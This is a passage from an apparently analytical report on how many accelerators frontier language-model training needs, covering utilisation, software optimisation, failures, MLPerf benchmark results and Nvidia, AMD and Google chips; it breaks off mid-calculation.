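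Developers had other reasons not to build such large models. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) calculated that the earlier trend would have produced models with nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, leading models shrank after GPT-4. Erdil estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, though the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two.

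Erdil attributes the decline in model size mainly to the cost of serving many users, which favours small models trained on more text, and to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which recommended smaller models than earlier formulas had. Models that write out long chains of reasoning also benefit from being cheap to run. Erdil expected sizes to grow again, so dense models may still reach 10 trillion parameters.

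If a developer did train one, speed would be a much greater obstacle than memory. Suppose the model trained on 24 trillion tokens, about as many as Beam did. A 30-day run at 40% utilisation would need about 556,000 Blackwell Ultras, although the training state would fit on 556. Even an 8.6-month run would need about 64,000.

Training still becomes harder to engineer when a model outgrows the devices joined by the fastest links, because data must then travel over slower ones. But that point has moved from about 20 billion parameters in an 8-device server to more than 500 billion in a 72-device rack, and better software has made it easier to train models beyond it. A forecast that training will change at a certain number of parameters or devices holds only for the hardware and software it was based on.

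## How engineering gets more training from each device

A developer can also reduce the number of devices a model needs by raising utilisation and goodput, without changing the chips. Most of this work is software, but the network and the data centre's repair procedures matter too.

### Waiting for memory

A device reads numbers from its memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. If it does too little arithmetic with each number, its arithmetic units have to wait for data. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs to do about 299 multiply-and-add operations per byte moved to stay busy, because it can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second but move only 3.35 terabytes per second. Multiplying two square matrices reaches that ratio when each has about 896 rows and columns, and smaller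 matrices leave some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

Attention falls far below the balance point if the software writes every intermediate result to memory. In each of GPT-3's layers, a text of 2,048 tokens produces a table of 2,048 × 2,048 scores for each of the 96 heads. Together, these tables take up 805 MB in 16-bit numbers. A simple program writes the scores to memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and then reads those back. On an H100, these four transfers take almost 1 millisecond, while the matrix arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

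In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which removed most of the memory traffic from the attention calculation. It works through the table of attention scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip and keeps running totals, so it never writes the whole table to memory. In the backward pass, it recalculates the blocks instead of storing them.

FlashAttention is a fused kernel. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and a fused kernel carries out several steps before it writes anything back to memory. Compilers can now fuse many simpler steps automatically. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models on two clusters of H100s. It reports that PyTorch's compiler, used properly, often matches handwritten kernels.

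### Waiting for other devices

Devices also wait while they exchange data. They can reduce this wait by continuing to calculate during the exchange. Nvidia did this for exchanges between experts, but the method can work for others too. In the backward pass, for instance, devices can average one layer's gradients while they calculate those of the layer before it. *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's account of its training system, reports that such overlapping raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points for a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs.

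How a developer splits the model determines how much data the devices must exchange. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends splitting the model as little as memory allows and using the remaining devices for data parallelism. Tensor and expert parallelism should stay inside one scale-up domain, and pipeline parallelism should connect the domains.

Splitting matrices too finely also makes the pieces inefficient to multiply. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) split each of GPT-3's matrices across four of a server's eight GPUs. Using all eight would have cut one dimension of each piece from 3,072 numbers to 1,536 and given each GPU less arithmetic per byte.

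A training job's speed also depends on where its servers are in the cluster. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, running a job on randomly chosen servers in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, because its traffic congests the network. Schedulers therefore try to give each job neighbouring servers.

Mixture-of-experts models put extra strain on the network because they send tokens in large bursts. Ordinary Ethernet routing assigns each burst to one path, so two bursts can collide on the same link while other links are free. Nvidia's Spectrum-X network spreads the packets of each burst over all available paths. It also slows the senders when many send to the same expert at once.

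### Pipeline gaps and uneven work

Interleaving shortens the idle gaps of pipeline parallelism by giving each device several small groups of layers from different parts of the model, instead of one large group. With p devices, m pieces of the batch and i groups of layers per device, the idle share is:

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + i × m)

In the earlier example of 8 devices and 64 pieces, each device was idle 10% of the time when it had one group. With four groups per device, idle time falls to 2.7%, but results pass between devices about four times as often. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, interleaving raised training speed by more than 10%.

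A newer schedule can remove the gaps completely by dividing the backward pass into its two calculations. Each device first calculates how the error depends on its inputs, because the preceding device needs that result. It calculates the gradients of its own parameters later, when it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this takes about twice as much memory as interleaving, but they consider the increase negligible in large clusters.

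Mixture-of-experts models also lose time because some experts receive more tokens than others, which overloads some devices while others wait, and because the experts' matrices are small. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time with the dense Llama 3.1 405B but less than 50% with DeepSeek-V3. Even after tuning, choosing experts and sorting tokens add about 9% to each layer's time. Engineers respond by combining several experts' multiplications in one kernel and by training the model to use its experts more evenly.

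The server's CPU can also slow down its accelerators. It has to start every kernel, and a fast GPU can finish a small one before the CPU has started the next. Nvidia's software reduces this delay by recording a sequence of kernels and replaying it with one command. According to Nvidia, the CPU often becomes the main bottleneck on 72-GPU racks once the arithmetic runs in FP8.

Because devices wait for one another at every step, a brief pause on one delays them all. Programs written in Python, for example, pause at unpredictable times to clear unused memory. Walsh and colleagues had every process do this at the same time, which made training faster and steadier.

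### Utilisation since 2021

The table gives utilisation as a share of each device's 16-bit peak.

| Model | Year | Type | Devices | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's trillion-parameter test | 2021 | Dense | 3,072 A100s | 39% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| ByteDance's 175-billion-parameter model | 2024 | Dense | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Dense | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
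| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | MoE | 2,048 H800s | 35% |
| Beam | 2026 | MoE | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

Nvidia reported 52% utilisation for its 2021 test, but that figure includes recalculated work. Without that work, utilisation was 39%. The PaLM figure comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and the Llama figure comes from Patel and Nishball. DeepSeek did not publish a utilisation figure in its technical report, but reported that training on a trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that works out at 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak.

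Unlike chip speed, utilisation has not risen steadily. The four dense models reached between 39% and 55%. The two mixture-of-experts models had lower utilisation, partly because they do less arithmetic for each exchange of data. Newer chips are also harder to use fully, because their arithmetic has sped up more than the links between servers. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% on at most 512 GPUs, so low utilisation also occurs outside very large clusters.

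Mixture-of-experts models can still be worth using at low utilisation because they do much less arithmetic per token. Such a model can need fewer devices at 21% utilisation than a dense model of the same total size needs at 50%.

### Why percentages in different formats do not compare

A shorter number format can lower utilisation even though it speeds up training, as in the 4-bit tests described earlier. The table shows this for two models trained with Nvidia's software in both BF16 and FP8.

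| Test | Format | Speed per device (TFLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of peak in its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on H100s | BF16 | 535 | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-3 on H100s | FP8 | 782 | 79% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s | BF16 | 857 | 34% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s | FP8 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |

With GPT-3, training is 46% faster in FP8, so comparing 39.5% with 54% would give the wrong idea of which format needs fewer devices.

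Some researchers divide training speed by the chip's BF16 peak, whatever number format they use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training on chips with a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and explains that the result measures effective training speed rather than how fully the 4-bit units are used. This makes runs on the same chip easy to compare. However, a fast enough 4-bit run could exceed 100%, so the figure doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. The safest measure for estimating device counts is the actual speed in TFLOP/s, which doesn't depend on a peak.

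### Gains on unchanged chips

Patel and Nishball compared versions of Nvidia's software from January to December 2024 by training GPT-3 on 128 H100s each time. In BF16, utilisation rose from 34% to 54% and training speed rose by 57%. In FP8, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5% and training speed rose by 34%. They credit several changes, including better fused kernels and communication software that occupies less of each GPU.

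In the running example of training GPT-3 in 30 days, the BF16 improvement cuts the number of H100s from 360 to 227. Moving to a chip 1.6 times as fast would have saved about as many devices. But H100s had been in wide use for a year when the comparison began, so their early users needed far more of them than you would expect from the chip's peak speed. The gains also slowed, with training speed for a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters improving only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

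Training throughput also rose on Blackwell Ultra. In *Setting a World Record for MoE Pre-Training on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, Nvidia reports training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB300s. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, describes a chart in which the same system reached that speed in June 2026, up from 1,088 TFLOP/s in November 2025. Nvidia attributes the 1.5-fold gain to software. Training DeepSeek-V3 on its full 14.8 trillion tokens in 30 days would take about 1,370 GB300s at the November speed and about 900 at the June speed, assuming no failures.

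Nvidia also presents 1,648 TFLOP/s as roughly three times the 606 it had earlier measured on GB200s, "in a single generation". Most of that gain cannot come from the hardware, because the GB200 and GB300 have the same peak speed in both BF16 and FP8. Nvidia's March 2026 paper, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, reports 1,048 TFLOP/s on GB200s and 1,233 on GB300s, a difference of only 18%. The rest of the threefold gain reflects newer software and possibly a different number format. The announcement does not specify the format, so 1,648 TFLOP/s could mean 66% utilisation of the BF16 peak or 33% of the FP8 peak.

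Benchmarks like these are faster than most real training runs. Nvidia's March tests forced the model to spread its tokens evenly over the experts, which removes one source of delay. Beam, a real run on the same kind of chip, reached about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU once it was running steadily, less than a third of the June record. The two models differ, so better engineering could not close the whole gap. Still, a device count based on the record would be much too low for a company training its first large model.

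### Failures and lost time

*MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting training time, divides a run into useful training, startup, fault recovery and checkpointing (saving copies of the training state).

Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) attributes most of these interruptions to hardware problems. Failures were rare per device, with about one interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU time. At the same rate, 1,000 GPUs would run for two days between interruptions and 100,000 GPUs for only half an hour. Training a given model on fewer devices therefore also makes the run more reliable, provided that each new device fails no more often than the old ones.

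**Checkpoints.** Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a failure destroys but takes more time. Suppose each save stops training for d minutes and failures occur every F minutes on average. Saving every t minutes costs a share d/t of the run, and each failure destroys t/2 minutes of work on average, so the total loss is:

d/t + t/(2F)

The least training time is lost when the interval between saves is t = √(2dF), where d is how long each save stops training and F is the average time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, F is about 186 minutes. If each save stops training for one minute, the best interval is 19 minutes and 10% of training time is lost. If each save stops training for five seconds, the best interval is under six minutes and the loss is 3%. Walsh and colleagues kept the pause short by copying the training state to the server's main memory, then writing it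 to disk in the background while training continued.

By default, PyTorch detects many failures only after a device has not responded for about 10 minutes. A 10-minute wait at each of Llama 3's interruptions would have added up to 70 hours, or 5% of the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes regular inspections that detect a failed operating system in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a crashed network card in 30.

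Testing can catch some faulty devices before a job begins. In Walsh and colleagues' two clusters, the scheduling software first has each GPU multiply two matrices, and removes the server if the test fails. Both clusters also needed an initial testing period, in which the team and its suppliers found problems such as badly seated cables.

**Spare devices.** Each server in Google's Ironwood pods controls four TPUs, so a pod of 9,216 chips has 2,304 servers. If each server worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. Google therefore keeps spares and connects them with optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light from one fibre to another within milliseconds.

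The switches join cubes of 64 TPUs, and any spare cube can replace a faulty one anywhere in the pod. Jouppi and colleagues explain that four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 of a pod's 144 cubes and leave 16 spare. That is one spare for every eight in use, the same ratio as in Beam's racks, so a count of installed devices would be 12.5% higher than a count of devices in use.

**Silent errors.** A defective chip can return wrong results without stopping, which may damage the model before anyone notices. Ironwood's matrix units have built-in tests for such defects, which run during manufacturing and operation. Another circuit repeats a random sample of operations in otherwise idle moments and compares the results. According to Jouppi and colleagues, these checks don't slow training, and they have found faulty chips that every other test missed.

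Google reported 97% goodput for Gemini 1.0, which it trained on TPU v4s, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which it trained across several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre. The drop is small for such a large increase in scale.

Beam's goodput averaged 77% over the run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it rose from 73.2% to 92.3% as engineers fixed problems. If goodput had been 92.3% from the start, Reflection could have kept the same schedule with about 1,000 fewer GPUs.

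The first systems built with a new generation of accelerators tend to be unreliable. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, whose copper connections between GPUs kept failing in ways that were hard to diagnose. Beam shows that developers can now complete such runs on the next version of the rack. But operators first have to make new systems reliable, so the number of devices a given model needs falls later than a chip's launch date would suggest.

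### What the engineering costs and who benefits

Making training software faster costs roughly the same whether it runs on a hundred devices or ten thousand, but the savings grow with the number of devices. Patel and Nishball estimate that running an H100 costs $1.42 an hour, or about $12,400 a year. On 128 H100s, a 10% gain in speed is equivalent to adding about 13 GPUs, which is worth about $160,000 a year and may not cover one specialist's salary. On 16,384 H100s, the same gain is equivalent to adding more than 1,600 GPUs, worth about $20 million a year.

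Testing also uses devices. Nvidia spent 1.4 million GPU-hours on making GB200s run a finished DeepSeek model more efficiently, and found 38 major improvements. The testing cost roughly $3 million, based on Patel and Nishball's estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. This work was on running models rather than training them, but it gives an idea of how much testing can be involved. More than 90% of the improvements also apply to other models, so one company's spending can benefit many users.

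DeepSeek-V3 shows how much engineering can achieve on limited hardware. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, whose links within a server are less than half as fast as the H100's. Its technical report describes several ways of coping with this:

- The model sends each token to experts on at most four servers, which limits traffic between servers.
- Custom communication code uses only 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks and leaves the rest free for arithmetic.
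- A pipeline schedule called DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that the exchange of tokens for one happens during the arithmetic of the other.
- Careful use of memory let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, along with all its communication.

Together with FP8 arithmetic, these methods let each H800 process about 1,540 tokens per second. In Nvidia's March 2026 benchmark of the same model on 1,024 H100s, which have faster links, each GPU processed 1,412 tokens per second.

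DeepSeek and Beam took almost the same training compute (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Pretraining took about 111,000 device-days for DeepSeek and about 135,000 for Beam, even though Beam's chips had more than twice the peak speed. DeepSeek's total may leave out time lost to failures, but Beam's total without that time is still about 104,000. DeepSeek's engineering, including its use of FP8, therefore made up for nearly all of the disadvantage of using chips one generation older.

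DeepSeek's frequently quoted training cost of about $5.6 million covers GPU time but not the research and experiments behind these methods, so the cost of achieving the known saving in devices is unknown.

Open software spreads such gains to developers who could not afford the work themselves. Nvidia publishes Megatron Core and contributes to two other open frameworks, TorchTitan and Google's JAX. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that, with DeepSeek-V3, TorchTitan rose from 199 TFLOP/s per GPU without optimisations to 1,197 with them, while JAX went from 418 tokens per second per GPU in January 2026 to 4,082 a few months later. These six- and tenfold gains are so large mostly because the starting points were poor. TorchTitan still reaches only 73% of Megatron Core's speed, so a developer who prefers it would need 38% more devices to match it.

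Patel and Nishball criticise Nvidia for adding new features to its own software long before they reach PyTorch, and suggest that the delay should be no more than a month. Private systems can stay ahead of open ones too. According to *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), ByteDance's production system trained a 352-billion-parameter model 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Two companies using identical chips could therefore need very different numbers of chips to train the same model in the same time.

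### Why adding devices lowers utilisation

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 54% can get at most 1.85 times as much training from each device by raising it, and a developer at 21% can get at most 4.8 times as much. Adding devices makes even the current level of utilisation hard to maintain.

Adding GPUs lowers utilisation if the amount of text per step stays the same, as in the earlier GPT-3 tests. *MegaScale* reports that utilisation fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as ByteDance increased the number of GPUs to 12,288. With the mixture-of-experts model in *MegaScale-MoE*, it fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, because each pipeline had fewer pieces of the batch to process and spent more of its time idle.

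Utilisation falls much less if the text processed per step grows with the number of devices. In Patel and Nishball's tests with Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, it stayed at around 54% between 576 and 2,304 H100s. With the 70-billion-parameter version in FP8, it fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048, so utilisation can still fall even when each device has the same amount of work.

However, beyond the critical batch size, adding more text per step barely improves the gradients, so the extra computation is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that this limit rises with roughly the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times the compute could use a batch only ten times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek found faster growth, close to the cube root, which would allow a batch a hundred times as large. In either case, the batch grows far more slowly than the number of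 devices would have to.

The developer must then split the model itself more finely. This makes the matrices on each device smaller, so the devices spend more of their time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model of these effects to find out how large a three-month run could become with H100s and 2024 methods. They estimate that utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at that time. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach that level around 2027.

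Faster links between servers that are already on sale would raise the limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible at any utilisation, because the training steps must run one after another, as must the layers within each step, and every message between devices takes some minimum time. Better connections could extend the limits by at most a factor of 100. Going further would require new approaches to training, such as models with fewer, wider layers or methods that tolerate much larger batches.

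Nobody has tested these estimates, because that would take millions of GPUs. The model makes optimistic assumptions, such as perfectly even use of experts, so utilisation could start to fall earlier. But it does not account for future improvements in algorithms, and a change in how the critical batch size grows would shift the limits substantially.

The estimates are among the best arguments for a technical threshold, but that threshold is measured in training compute rather than devices. Performing 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, at 40% utilisation in BF16, would take about 3.2 million H100s or 800,000 Rubins. Each Rubin would need memory and links about four times as fast as an H100's, or it would hit the same bottleneck sooner.

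## Training times measured at equal device counts

The formula for device counts multiplies several uncertain numbers, but a benchmark can directly measure how long a whole training run takes. The best-known is MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it measures how fast systems can train models to a target quality. Each test fixes the model, the data and the target, and companies submit their training time and the number of devices they used. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that the tests cover full systems, including software, and that other participants review the results.

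Each MLPerf run has to reach the target, so its training times reflect any learning lost to shorter number formats, which speed tests don't measure. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B entirely in 4 bits never reached the target, so AMD switched to 8 bits for the last part of the run.

### What MLPerf leaves out

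The runs are short. In November 2026, 1,024 GB300s finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in about 8 minutes. At the record speed Nvidia reported that June, they would have processed about 3 billion tokens in that time, roughly 1/5,000 of the tokens used to fully pretrain the model.

A run of this size and length rarely has a hardware failure. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, only about one in 370 would be interrupted. MLPerf therefore measures the combined effect of peak speed and utilisation but hardly measures goodput.

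Short runs also give too much weight to the settings used at the start of training. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by the participants, includes an example from the server maker HPE. On one rack of GB300s, HPE cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up, the opening steps in which the updates gradually get larger. It reduced the time to 50 minutes by also processing less text per step. HPE entered these results in the Open division, which allows more changes than the Closed division used for most comparisons. Warm-up takes up very little of a run that lasts months, so a developer could not expect a tenfold saving in a run of that length.

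Companies also tune their entries heavily. For its largest entry in June 2025, Nvidia split Llama 3.1 405B across 2,496 GB200s in a layout designed for the GPUs' racks. The layout used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each of the 39 racks, so the published count leaves out 312 GPUs.

Training times can differ at equal device counts even between chips of the same generation. The benchmarking company KRAI found that the fine-tuning test took 30–35% longer on GH200s than on H200s, although both have Hopper GPUs. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, which KRAI thinks largely explains the difference.

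### Llama 3.1 405B on 512 devices

In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) replaced its GPT-3 test with one based on Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows training times on 512 devices. Nvidia gives the first two training times in minutes, and the other two are calculated from the speeds relative to the H100 that Nvidia published after the November round.

| Chip | Round | Format | Minutes | Speed relative to H100 | Gain over previous row |
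|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | June 2025 | FP8 | 269 | 1 | – |
| GB200 | June 2025 | FP8 | 121 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GB200 | November 2025 | FP4 | about 84 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| GB300 | November 2025 | FP4 | about 64 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The rows separate most of the causes. The first gain, 2.2-fold, comes from the hardware, since both chips used 8-bit numbers. It reflects faster links and more memory as well as faster arithmetic, and is close to the 2.5-fold difference in peak FP8 speed. The second gain comes from the shorter format and newer software on the same chips. The third also comes from hardware, but it depends on using 4-bit numbers, because the GB300 has a higher peak speed than the GB200 only in 4-bit arithmetic.

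The effects of format and software are harder to separate from each other. In Nvidia's earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model, training was 1.2 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If FP4 gave the same speedup here, software would account for another factor of 1.2. FP4 probably contributed more than it did in the earlier test, because matrix multiplications take up more of the training time in a larger model.

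If speed scales with the number of devices, about 122 GB300s could do the work of 512 H100s in the same 269 minutes. HPE's initial time of 475 minutes on one rack supports this estimate. If all 72 GPUs took part, that run used 570 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,300 for the H100s, a ratio of 4.0. Part of the GB300 entry's advantage, though, comes from having had five more months of software development than the H100 entry.

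Later rounds continued the trend at larger scale. Nvidia reported that 5,120 Blackwell GPUs took 10 minutes in November 2025. In June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave took 9.77 minutes with 4,096 GB300s, 20% fewer devices.

### Gains on the same chips

Repeated entries with the same chip and the same number of devices show how much format and software contribute without new hardware.

| Chip | Test | Devices | Rounds | Change of format | Gain |
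|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | June to November 2025 | FP8 to FP4 | 1.4 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 8B | 512 | November 2025 to June 2026 | None | 1.12 |
| GB300 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 512 | November 2025 to June 2026 | None | 1.0 |
| AMD MI355X | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | November 2025 to June 2026 | FP8 to FP4 | 1.13 |
| AMD MI355X | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 | November 2025 to June 2026 | FP8 to FP4, then back | 1.19 |

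Nvidia already used FP4 for its language models in November 2025, so its two later gains, both small, come from software alone. The fine-tuning test took 0.40 minutes in both rounds.

Software matters more for models that engineers have only recently begun to optimise. MLCommons added two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, in June 2026. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia lists speed gains of 8% from fused kernels and from running each training step without waiting for the CPU, 5% from assigning tokens to experts faster, 8% from better overlap of communication and arithmetic, and 4% from dividing the layers more evenly. Multiplied together, these gains make training 1.27 times as fast. For the much smaller GPT-OSS, the first of these changes alone raised speed by 93%.

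### Equal time instead of equal counts

A developer with a deadline needs to know how many devices of each kind would finish training in the same time. The DeepSeek-V3 results from June 2026 allow this comparison. The times come from a chart that Mujtaba reproduced in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*.

| Devices | GB200 (minutes) | GB300 (minutes) | GB300 speed relative to GB200 |
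|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 1.21 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 | 3.09 | 1.42 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.65 |

Training took 3.09 minutes with 4,096 GB300s and 3.34 minutes with 8,192 GB200s. Half as many devices therefore trained the model slightly faster, although at 4,096 devices the GB300 was only 1.42 times as fast as the GB200. This was possible because doubling the number of GB200s from 4,096 to 8,192 made training only 1.31 times as fast. If speed had increased in proportion to the number of devices, switching to GB300s would have reduced the number needed by 30% instead of 50%.

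Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes the run with 8,192 GB200s as Nvidia's own, while CoreWeave ran the three largest GB300 clusters. Some of the difference may therefore also come from the two companies' networks and tuning. At 256 devices the GB300's lead was 21%, close to the 18% that Nvidia measured with the same model in March.

Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead to its larger memory and higher power limit. Peak speed does not explain the lead, because CoreWeave trained in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which the two chips have the same peak speed.

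### Diminishing returns

At a larger scale, GB300s have the same problem as GB200s, in that training speed grows more slowly than the number of devices. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 GB300s made training 1.79 times as fast, but going from 4,096 to 8,192 made it only 1.53 times as fast. In November 2026, a run on 10,240 GB300s finished 5.8 times as fast as one on 1,024, so it used 72% more device time to train the same model.

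Google's results suggest that the test itself is partly responsible. Google entered its Ironwood chips in November 2026 and reported 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 chips. *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives times of 5.03 minutes on 2,048 chips, 2.62 on 4,096 and 1.70 on 8,192. The last doubling made training 1.54 times as fast, almost the same gain as with GB300s, although Google uses different chips and a different network.

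A likely reason is that the critical batch size in such a short test is probably too small to keep 8,192 devices busy. A full pretraining run can usually use larger batches, so it should lose less efficiency as the number of devices grows.

The equal-count ratio is therefore the better guide for most long runs. The equal-time ratio matters when a developer has so many devices that adding more barely shortens training. Faster chips then reduce the number of devices needed by a larger factor than their speedup.

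### Results from AMD

AMD's chips perform close to Nvidia's previous generation on small tests. In June 2025, AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 in fine-tuning, which IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* described as a sign that AMD was one generation behind. A year later, AMD (2026) reported that the MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 in fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and within 6% in pretraining Llama 3.1 8B.

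By then Nvidia had moved on to the GB300. In the June 2026 round, eight devices of each type took the following times:

| Chip | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning (minutes) | Llama 3.1 8B pretraining (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 8.27 | 86.8 |
| GB200 | 7.86 | 82.2 |
| GB300 | 5.61 | 63.5 |

With perfect scaling, matching the GB300's time would take 47% more MI355Xs in the first test and 37% more in the second. But the MI355X finished the fine-tuning test 3.5 times as fast as AMD's MI300X had a year earlier, thanks to new hardware, better software and 4-bit arithmetic.

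There is much less evidence on large AMD clusters. AMD made its first entries with more than one server in June 2026, and no company used AMD chips for DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B in that round. In the largest AMD entry, 512 MI300Xs trained FLUX.1, an image generator, in 74 minutes. That was only 24% faster than 64 of AMD's MI325Xs, the next model after the MI300X, which took 92 minutes. A cluster of 32 GB300s took 66 minutes with one-sixteenth as many devices as the MI300X cluster, but the MI300X cluster's poor scaling explains much of that 16-fold difference.

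### Does Rubin need a quarter as many GPUs?

Nvidia projects that a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s could train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in a month. This is also an equal-time comparison, but nobody has carried out the run. Rubin's peak speeds in 8-bit and 4-bit formats are only 3.5 times the GB200's, so using a quarter as many devices with both chips in the same format also requires about 14% higher utilisation on Rubin, or better scaling because the cluster has fewer devices.

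Measured training results for Rubin have been available since 16 November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 at equal GPU counts in seven tests. In the DeepSeek-V3 test, Rubin was about twice as fast, taking 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs compared with 8.03 minutes for the GB300. In the other six tests, it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It was only 1.4 times as fast in a new test of reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing part of training.

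The projection uses the older GB200 as its baseline, so these ratios understate how close Rubin comes to the projection. The table compares Rubin with the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3.

| Comparison | Rubin speed relative to GB200 | Rubins per 100 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's projection | 4 | 25 |
| CoreWeave's entries, 256 GPUs each | 2.7 | 37 |
| Nvidia's Rubin entry and the June GB200 entry, 256 GPUs each | 2.1 | 48 |
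| 1,024 Rubins and 4,096 GB200s at nearly equal time | – | 25 |

The second row comes from CoreWeave, which trained the model in 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubins. Its ratio of 2.7 implies that its GB200s took about 48 minutes. The June entry took 33.4 minutes on the same number of GB200s, so CoreWeave's slower baseline makes Rubin look better. The third row compares the faster GB200 result with the 16 minutes that *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives for 256 Rubins.

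The last row matches Nvidia's claim. In June, 4,096 GB200s took 4.38 minutes, and in November, 1,024 Rubins took 4.14. But the Rubin result had five more months of software development behind it, and the GB200s were already losing efficiency at that scale. Koparkar's Rubins kept about 97% of their efficiency when scaled from 256 to 1,024 devices, whereas the GB200s lost more than half of theirs between 256 and 4,096. The comparison is good evidence that a quarter of the devices can be enough for this short test, but weaker evidence for a month-long run with much larger batches.

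Rubin's lead may grow, because these were its first entries and Nvidia has already reported faster times in three tests with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified those times. Rubin also gained most on the largest mixture-of-experts model, the kind of model in the projection. But new software often speeds up older chips too. If Rubin gained another factor of 1.4, as the GB200 did when it moved to FP4, Rubin's lead in the third row would rise to about 2.9, but only if the GB200 got no faster.

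The number of Rubins needed to train a model of this size depends heavily on the ratio used. Suppose the model activates about 470 billion parameters, the same share as Beam, so that training takes 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 1,048 TFLOP/s that Nvidia measured on GB200s with DeepSeek-V3 in March, a 30-day run without failures would need about 103,000 GB200s. The same run would need about 26,000 Rubins at Nvidia's projected ratio, 38,000 at CoreWeave's and 49,000 at the ratio in the third row. The smallest of these clusters would be 25 times as large as the biggest group of Rubins in the November results.

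## How much larger a model the same number of devices can train

A developer who gets faster chips can keep the same number of devices and train a larger model. Suppose a developer has 1,024 devices for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. It runs them at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and loses no time to failures. The training compute is then:

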